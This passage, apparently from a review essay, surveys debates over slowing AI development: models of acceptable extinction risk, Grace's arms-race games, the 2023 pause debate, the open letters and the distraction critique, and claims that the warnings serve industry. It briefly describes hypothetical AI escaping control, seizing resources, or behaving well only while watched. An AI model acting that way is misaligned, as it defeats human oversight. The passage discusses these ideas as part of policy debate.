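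Jones says he made up the 1% annual risk, and the results are very sensitive to it. If the risk is 2%, the initial cost is 12% of consumption and the gain is still 10%, so nobody in the table should ever switch the AI on. Many researchers would have trouble saying whether the true figure is closer to 1% or 2%.

Even cautious people would accept much more risk if AI also brought medical advances. In a second version of the model, Jones replaced the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. People with a γ of 2 would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% in return for faster growth alone. If the AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they would accept up to 29%. Extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction destroys, and their value does not shrink as people get richer. Bostrom's very high limits also depend on such medical gains.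 For anyone who doubts that superintelligence would soon cure ageing, the much lower figures that Jones found for wealth are therefore more relevant.

Jones also tried giving more weight to the future. When AI brings only wealth, this makes people more cautious, as in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003). When AI also lengthens lives, it makes them more willing to gamble, because all later generations would live longer too. In one case the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Jones was comparing a gamble now with no gamble ever, so this result is compatible with Bostrom's argument. If people can get the same long lives a few decades later at a lower risk, caring about future generations is a reason to wait. Jones agrees that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling.

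### Grace's case for thinking about it

These calculations assume that people can choose when AI arrives. In the early 2020s, many of those who feared AI most thought this was impossible. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that they had dismissed the idea of slowing AI without much thought. She observed that they were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought it delusional to try to persuade a number of people not to build a dangerous one. She wanted them to judge the two projects by the same standard.

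Her main evidence was that people often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering have all advanced more slowly than they could have. Even without a treaty, countries with very different cultures have nearly all refrained from genetically altering babies, though the practice might make them more competitive. Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

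The examples make it hard to argue that technology can't be stopped. But they don't show that stopping AI would be easy, because none of those technologies was as valuable to its owners, or as easy to copy, as advanced AI may be. The vaccine example also supports Bostrom's side, because caution in that case probably led to a great many deaths.

Grace thought that even a short delay could be valuable. One extra year gives eight billion people a year each, and only a small part of that time has to go into something useful. Governments and public opinion also change, and opinion sometimes shifts within weeks, as it did in February 2020. She doubted that regulators would need to understand AI to slow it, since badly designed rules slow things down every day. That is a fair point if the aim is to slow AI research in general, but clumsy rules might also slow the safety research that some people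 want to continue at full speed.

She also addressed the hope behind Bostrom's arithmetic, which she had heard from people who did not want to die just before ageing was cured. She suggested directing more effort into narrow medical AI, which might deliver some of the benefit without a system that pursues its own goals. She was not certain about any of this. She tentatively thought people should try to slow AI, and said more firmly that they should think about doing so.

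### The race as a game

The most common reply to Grace was that if careful people slow down, careless people will build powerful AI first. She answered with a series of two-player games. In the basic one, each of two countries decides whether to build powerful AI. Building uses up 1 unit, and if only one country builds, it takes 10 units from the other. This is an ordinary arms race, in which each country should build regardless of what the other does.

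Grace then added a chance that building AI destroys everything, in which case both countries lose 10 units whoever built it. If that chance is 50%, the average results are as follows, with country A's result first:

| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **A holds back** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

If country B builds, country A loses less by building too, and if B holds back, A does better by also holding back. The same is true for B, so they could end up both building or both holding back, and both would prefer that neither builds.

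Other levels of risk give different games. Write *p* for the chance of destruction. A country that builds alone gets 9 − 20*p* on average, and if both build, each gets −1 − 10*p*. Comparing these with the results of holding back gives three ranges:

- Below 45%, each country should build whatever the other does. If *p* is 20%, they end up with −3 each when they could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma that people usually have in mind when they talk about an AI race, and an agreement to stop needs inspections because both sides would gain by cheating.
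- Between 45% and 90%, each should copy the other. An agreement needs only trust, since neither side gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.
- Above 90%, neither should build even if the other does.

Grace stressed that she had invented the numbers, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of a research programme. If extinction counted as a loss of 50 units instead of 10, the first threshold would fall from 45% to 15%, so the range of risks at which each country has reason to build whatever the other does would be much narrower. The second threshold would stay at 90%, because a country that holds back while the other builds is just as exposed to extinction.

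The game is more worrying when the players disagree about the risk. Suppose A puts it at 10% and B puts it at 60%. A will build regardless. B expects −7 from building and −10 from holding back, so B builds too, and joins a race that it thinks nobody should run. Many people at safety-minded companies describe their own position in much the same way. B's restraint would achieve nothing here, but B could achieve a lot by convincing A that the risk is higher than A thinks. If the danger is extreme, Grace expects that spreading good information would be enough, just as people don't need a treaty to keep them from eating sand.

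The table also treats safety as fixed. In a more elaborate model, Grace let each side divide its effort between safety and speed, with half of one side's safety work also benefiting the other. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts no effort into safety. Even then, a player does best to put all its effort into safety and lose the race, because giving the likely winner half the safety work it needs is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe machine. This result depends on the rival using the safety research, which a rival in a hurry might not do.

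Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

### The 2023 debate over a pause

The argument turned to concrete proposals in 2023 with the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. That summer Otto Barten and Joep Meindertsma, who run two groups that campaign on the danger, went further. They wanted governments to ban training any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, until regulators were convinced that a model would not escape control. Later that year the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, held a week-long debate on pausing. Nora Belrose argued there, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), that a pause would increase the danger.

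Belrose, an AI researcher, did not believe every important country would join a pause. She expected the least careful researchers to take jobs in countries that stayed out, or to work for them remotely, and she expected illegal laboratories to spend less on safety than legal ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, describes a similar worry about companies. Those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a pause that others ignored would use up their lead over less careful developers.

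Barten and Meindertsma argued that governments could enforce a pause because only large companies and data centres could train the leading models. The leading laboratories were in the United States and Britain, so those two governments could begin quickly and negotiate with others, including China, afterwards. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about rivals if the pause is short, but it gets weaker with each year that other countries have to catch up. Grace pointed out that if fear of China is what stops America from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so, though someone in the Chinese government would have to want a slowdown.

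Belrose's second objection was that a pause could create an overhang, a buildup of unused computing power. A typical pause would stop companies from training larger models but not chipmakers from improving chips. Belrose noted that the computing power available for a given price had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, companies could train far more powerful models almost immediately. People would have had no chance to learn from the models in between, and Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps like this.

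The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. At the same rate, six months adds about 15% to the computing power that a given sum buys, and two years adds about 74%, so the objection barely applies to the six-month pause in the open letter. Even after a ten-year pause, companies would have chips no better than they would have had without one, and probably worse, since sales to AI developers help pay for new designs. The pause would still have delayed powerful AI, but progress towards it would have been less gradual. Governments could restore some of that gradual progress by raising the limit in steps, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage anything so careful. Barten and Meindertsma wanted to regulate hardware as well, which would shrink the overhang but require more enforcement.

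Belrose also argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and she thought the theories they produced then, including Bostrom's and Russell's, had aged badly. She thought a pause would recreate those conditions. She found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned than it already was, so researchers would have little left to learn from it.

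Her history is a good reason not to have paused in 2015, but a weaker reason not to pause once models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, as later models often have. If the argument is right, it favours pausing late, as Bostrom recommends, over never pausing. It is hard to recognise when it is late enough. Bostrom warns that if people pause too early and conclude that the pause was pointless, they may refuse to pause when it matters.

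Belrose's last objection was that even a successful worldwide ban would be dangerous, because it would need a worldwide authority to enforce it. She feared that this authority might become a permanent tyranny, which she counted as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Bostrom similarly fears that a temporary ban would become permanent, since a tightly enforced global agreement would leave nowhere for the research to continue. Grace couldn't see why research would never restart after a halt. Advocates of a pause can add that racing ahead may also concentrate power in whichever company or government controls the first superintelligence.

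As Belrose recognised, these objections do not all apply to the same pause. For example, rivals could not carry on if a world government stopped them, so those two objections cannot both apply. But a measure that avoids one problem tends to run into another, and all of the problems get worse the longer a pause lasts. Inspectors could probably enforce a pause of some months by watching a few large data centres. But Belrose expected training hardware to become steadily cheaper and smaller, and after a few decades, enforcing a ban might mean monitoring what people do with their home computers.

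## The open letters of 2023 to 2025 and the charge of distraction

### A six-month pause

The pause that Belrose and her opponents argued about was proposed in an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause, and that governments should impose one if the companies would not. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would meanwhile make existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable, so the letter proposed redirecting research as well as halting some of it.

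In 2015 the institute's organisers had insisted that they did not want to slow AI research. Now they wrote of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand. The signatories cited OpenAI's own statement that developers might at some point need to get independent reviews before training new systems and agree to limit the growth of computing power, and wrote that "that point is now."

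No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If that was true, a six-month pause might have made little difference to OpenAI. In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blamed the race between the companies. He wanted someone outside them to have a "pause button" ready in case AI started to look much more dangerous.

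Olle Haggstrom, who signed the letter, told the magazine that he had never expected a pause and considered the letter a success because it put the risk on the public agenda. Politicians took up the subject that year, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were drawing their attention to AI anyway, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 of the earliest signatories to ask what they had meant by signing. They heard from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

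They did agree that AI was moving too fast, and they wanted somebody to hear it. Some wanted to reach the companies. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave cautious companies "some cover". Benjamin Kuipers, who had seen important concerns in Weizenbaum's book in 1976, said the companies were not trying to destroy the world but did not trust one another to stop. Others wanted to reach regulators or the public. Alan Winfield said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.

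Most worried about convincing falsehoods, people becoming attached to chatbots, lost jobs, badly treated data workers and the power of a few companies. They did not expect an apocalypse. James Koppel was an exception, arguing that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

Struckman and Kupiec did the study for a course, and people who answer a student's email may not be typical of the thousands who signed. Their sample is too small to show what share of signatories feared extinction, but it shows that a signature was poor evidence of that fear. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) partly conceded this by acknowledging that not all signatories fully agreed with the institute. The study also shows that some signatories had much the same worries as the critics who said the letter ignored present harms.

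### Asking for more, and for less

A week after the date on the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in *Time* why he had not signed it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter understated the danger. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more, and that people would not survive a failed first attempt, so they could not learn from it.

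He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

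The proposal divided even people who shared his fears. One reader of extracts posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* agreed that the plan made sense for someone 99% sure of doom, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like most experts, put the risk below 20%. That doesn't quite follow, because a 20% chance that everyone dies would justify accepting a much smaller chance of nuclear war, provided the threat of airstrikes prevented the catastrophe. The plan's weakness is that this threat is most dangerous against countries that can retaliate. Another reader pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

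The Center for AI Safety published the next public call on 30 May 2023, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It was a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of the three leading frontier companies. The sentence did not mention a pause, a law or a deadline, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The statement is better evidence of its signatories' fears than the pause letter, but it committed them to very little.

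In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which led to the international report that Bengio chairs. Meanwhile, AI companies continued to train larger models.

### From a pause to a prohibition

Yudkowsky returned to his argument in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book with Nate Soares, who leads the institute Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. They argue that developers train modern AI rather than design it part by part, so nobody chooses the goals it ends up with. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, a machine trained to please its makers might pursue something quite different once it had more options. They argue that instrumental convergence would then lead a superintelligent machine to take the resources people need to live.

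In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone. They want a treaty that puts powerful chips under international supervision, and suggest that the limit for unsupervised owners could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Their confidence is much harder to defend than their caution. If an argument has five steps and each has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 59% likely. A government that believed that estimate would still have good reason to act.

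A month later the Future of Life Institute made its most popular request, for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October. More than 15,000 people had signed by that evening, according to the Institute, which later listed 134,015 signatures, compared with 31,810 for the pause letter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories from well beyond the field, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had served presidents of opposite parties, along with evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

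Even prominent supporters disagreed about what they had signed. Stuart Russell told the institute that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal "call for a global ban". The text is closer to a ban, since a developer who proved that a system was safe would still have to wait for public support. In one respect, the statement was easier to sign than the pause letter, which would have stopped work on the next generation of models. The statement applied to superintelligence, which did not exist yet, and the institute did not specify which research counted as developing it.

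The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark used the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95% include anyone who was unsure or wanted only light rules.

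No government has imposed the prohibition. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the 2023 letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

### What the warnings are supposed to crowd out

The best-known attack on the pause letter came from people whose work it cited. The letter's first reference was the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, over which Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied within days that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They listed worker exploitation, the taking of data on a huge scale, a flood of synthetic media that spreads prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also named people who should have a say, such as immigrants facing automated border surveillance, artists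 whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

"None" was too strong, because the letter's signatories had asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and proposed liability for harm. Gebru and her colleagues themselves welcomed its proposal for watermarks. But the letter did not mention the workers or the data, and its writers were thinking mainly of more powerful systems. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

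Gebru and colleagues also argued that talk of future AI could itself do harm. Phrases such as "powerful digital minds" encourage people to imagine someone behind the text and so trust it too much. They also make the machine seem responsible for what it does, when the company that built it should be held accountable. On this view, a warning about rogue AI can weaken demands for accountability even if it takes no money or time from anything else.

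*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gave the fullest account of why attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have fixed budgets and researchers can study only so much. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public attention tends to gather around one issue. Extinction is so much worse than anything else that it can dominate attention even when it is very unlikely. In the essay's account, this draws attention away from other work, including work on surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effect of AI on jobs.

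Critics of the letters also feared that the resulting laws would be badly designed. A ban on publishing powerful models might make sense as a way to keep a rogue AI from spreading, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small firms to compete with large ones. The critics thought that focusing on catastrophe set back work on present harms, even though that work would also make a later catastrophe less likely.

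They supported some research on the risk of extinction and thought most people raising the alarm were sincere. They opposed only making that risk a global priority. They also admitted that alarm about rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. That matters because, if people take cues from one another, a frightening warning could make them pay more attention to everything AI does. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, so the companies had people on both sides.

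The claim that focusing on future risks hurts work on present harms, but not the reverse, is also doubtful. Work on present harms would protect people from only some later ones. Better defences against scams and manipulation would help against a machine that tried to manipulate people, but auditing hiring software for bias would do little about a system that behaves well only while it is being watched.

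### What five headlines did to readers

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments from the first half of 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

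They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

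The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
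| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If attention had simply moved from one danger to the other, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Most rose slightly, though only the increase in Study 1 was clearly more than chance. The exception was a 0.42-point drop in how serious Study 2 participants thought immediate harms would be, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance and did not recur in Study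 3. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 in Study 3 implies that the true effect there probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about biased software. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. Participants also rated existential and immediate harms as about equally serious if they happened, which is strange if they took the existential ones literally. Their ratings are therefore a poor guide to how they would divide a budget. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, while critics worry about years of coverage.

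Hoes put the result modestly in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went further, saying that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". But Gebru and colleagues and the *Noema* essayists had been talking largely about laws, money and whose views are heard, and asking the public to rate dangers cannot measure those.

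### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction, counting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treating the effects on institutions as an open question. Swoboda and colleagues had tried to answer part of that question by checking each step of the distraction argument against events.

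The first step in the charge of distraction is that warnings of extinction attract investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the warnings. They respond to the complaint that technology executives dominate the debate by noting that executives also dominated tobacco and energy policy, usually by playing down risks. They also doubt that companies steer discussion toward the future to escape blame for present harms. Their example is Google, whose image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024. Its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. The example is weak, because a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk to legislators about future risks.

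Their evidence on legislators is stronger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In 2025 he signed a law on catastrophic risks and another on companion chatbots within a few weeks of each other. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

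The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the distraction claim. Three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic risks, and one was about democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling present harms. This division of work would be reasonable if those bodies got as much attention from heads of government as the summit did, but they probably did not.

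Funders continued to support the critics in 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its largest earlier grant to the group. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But the critics' share of all spending could have shrunk even if their total funding grew, and they might have received still more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

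All of this evidence is limited because nobody can see what legislators and funders would have done without the warnings. Researchers could partly address this by comparing committees or foundations that heard the warnings at different times. They could also check whether the number of news stories about biased software or surveillance fell after each open letter, compared with coverage in countries where the letter got little notice.

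Swoboda and colleagues give an example of a real trade-off. A developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning the training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless. Other measures serve both purposes. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, in asking for American laws that address present and future harms together. Haggstrom thinks the two camps should unite against companies that give neither what it wants.

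### When a shift of attention is a mistake

Even if warnings of extinction did take attention from present harms, critics would still have to show that the attention had gone to something less important. The *Noema* essayists compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, on which governments sensibly spend little because it is so unlikely. The comparison works only if an AI catastrophe is also very unlikely, so here the distraction claim depends on the claim that the danger is overestimated.

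The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics set the standard of proof too high. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) answered a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers put the risk of such a disaster at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price suggested, as a crude upper limit, that a technology that might kill everyone should be no riskier than a commercial flight, where the chance of a serious accident is about 1 in 10 million.

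One objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything if someone described a bad enough outcome. Price replied that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Many experts do give such probabilities, but the critics think those experts are wrong. Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss the danger without studying it, and the *Noema* essayists agreed that some people should study it, but the rule does not determine how many people should do so.

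Whether a government should assign one more official to extinction risk or to a present harm depends partly on how likely extinction is. Suppose the official would either remove a millionth of the extinction risk or save one life by working on the present harm. If the risk is 1%, the work on extinction would save 80 lives on average out of 8 billion, even without counting future generations. If the risk is 1 in 10 million, it would save less than a thousandth of a life on average. The choice also depends on whether the official would achieve anything at all, which is easier to check for work on biased software than for work on a machine that nobody has built.

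## 2023 to early 2026: do the warnings serve commercial interests?

The *Noema* essayists thought most people warning of extinction were sincere. Other critics asked what the companies repeating the warnings stood to gain. A warning could lead to rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, make a product sound powerful, or draw attention away from what a company is doing now. Each explanation implies different behavior by the companies, so the explanations can be tested against what the companies have done.

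### Rules that rivals cannot afford

In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun of Meta accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". In posts collected by DailyAI, he wrote that they were attempting regulatory capture, and that rules inspired by talk of catastrophe could wipe out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and so leave a few companies in control of what people read and see. Andrew Ng made the same accusation that week, saying in SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) that some large companies would rather not compete with open models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He favoured "thoughtful regulation" but thought licensing AI was a colossally dumb idea.

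The motive was plausible. DailyAI also quotes a leaked Google memo from earlier that year, whose author wrote that outside developers were doing things with $100 that Google struggled to do with $10 million.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, had already given the argument its best-known form in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which borrowed the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s because they believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of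 2010, which followed the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were too big to fail, but those banks are now much larger.

Regulation can help a large company by burdening its smaller competitors more. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. If companies warn about AI in order to gain this advantage, one would expect them to ask for binding rules, want those rules to cover small firms and open models, and support such laws when legislators propose them.

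### Danger as advertising

Andreessen also suspected that people warning about AI were boasting. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer, who agonised over having led the work on the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A commercial version of this suspicion is that warnings help sell AI, because investors conclude that a program able to threaten humanity must also be able to replace an office worker. On this theory, the people with the most AI to sell should voice the most alarm. The suspicion returned in autumn 2026, when companies that were asking for a slower pace were also preparing to sell shares.

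The executives with the most to gain from AI have mostly not been the ones warning about it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, compared AI to a microwave oven. Sam Altman of OpenAI put less emphasis on the danger as his commercial stake grew, the opposite of what the theory that warnings serve commercial interests implies. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His September 2024 essay on AI's future, published while OpenAI was raising billions of dollars, did not mention extinction.

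That is good evidence that the industry in general does not sell AI by frightening people, but weaker evidence about a young company. OpenAI may have needed alarm to attract researchers and attention when it had no products, then stopped needing it after ChatGPT. But a sincere founder who became less worried, or who had investors to reassure, would have left the same record.

### Future harms in place of present ones

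The most recent version of the self-interest claim comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives have found a better method than the tobacco industry's promotion of doubt. By talking about disasters that have not happened, he says, they make documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggest that only the makers of AI can control it. He does not think they needed to coordinate. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules of American companies. Within months she was pushing to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

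Academics have made related arguments about safety work. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worried that such work could give exploitative systems "a veneer of safety". Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety research to steer governments towards voluntary standards. For example, a company can say that the science of testing models is too young to write into law, and that officials should help it mature first. Yew and Judge do not claim that the research is useless. The science may be too young, but a company that benefits from delay has little reason to say when the science has matured.

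The AI Act does not fit well with the claim that companies talk about future dangers to escape responsibility for present ones. If they did so successfully, laws on present harms should weaken when talk of extinction is at its height. Legislators finished the Act in the months after the extinction statement, and the version they adopted in 2024 kept its rules for AI used in hiring, policing and credit. They also required the makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so talk of catastrophe seems to have added to the largest companies' obligations. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone parts of the Act, it cited simplicity and competitiveness.

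Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, including 75 Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits, one of them Bletchley. They marked 249 instances of tactics that can lead to regulatory capture, such as lobbying, ignoring existing laws and hiring former officials. In 49 of the articles, they found arguments that justified such tactics. None of the 11 recurring arguments concerned catastrophe. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15).

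The coding involved a lot of judgement. The two people reading each article chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their differences. They were also looking mainly for arguments against regulation, so they might have missed a company that used catastrophe to argue for rules of its own design. The count still makes it hard to believe the claim in Kayser-Bril's title that extinction is the industry's most successful strategy.

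### Altman's licence and OpenAI's white paper

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). This is close to what LeCun and Ng would expect, since a licence is a barrier to entry. But Altman wanted the licence to apply to the leading companies. According to GeekWire, he said that only a few companies could train frontier models and that there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". He also said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though Fortune (2023) quoted him as adding, "We still need them to comply with things."

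Fortune also quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on why the company had stopped publishing its models. He expected that releasing very powerful AI would come to look unwise, but admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". So OpenAI had a commercial reason and a safety reason for the same policy, and its own chief scientist ranked the commercial one higher. (It released two open-weight models in August 2025, by which time Chinese companies had made such models popular.)

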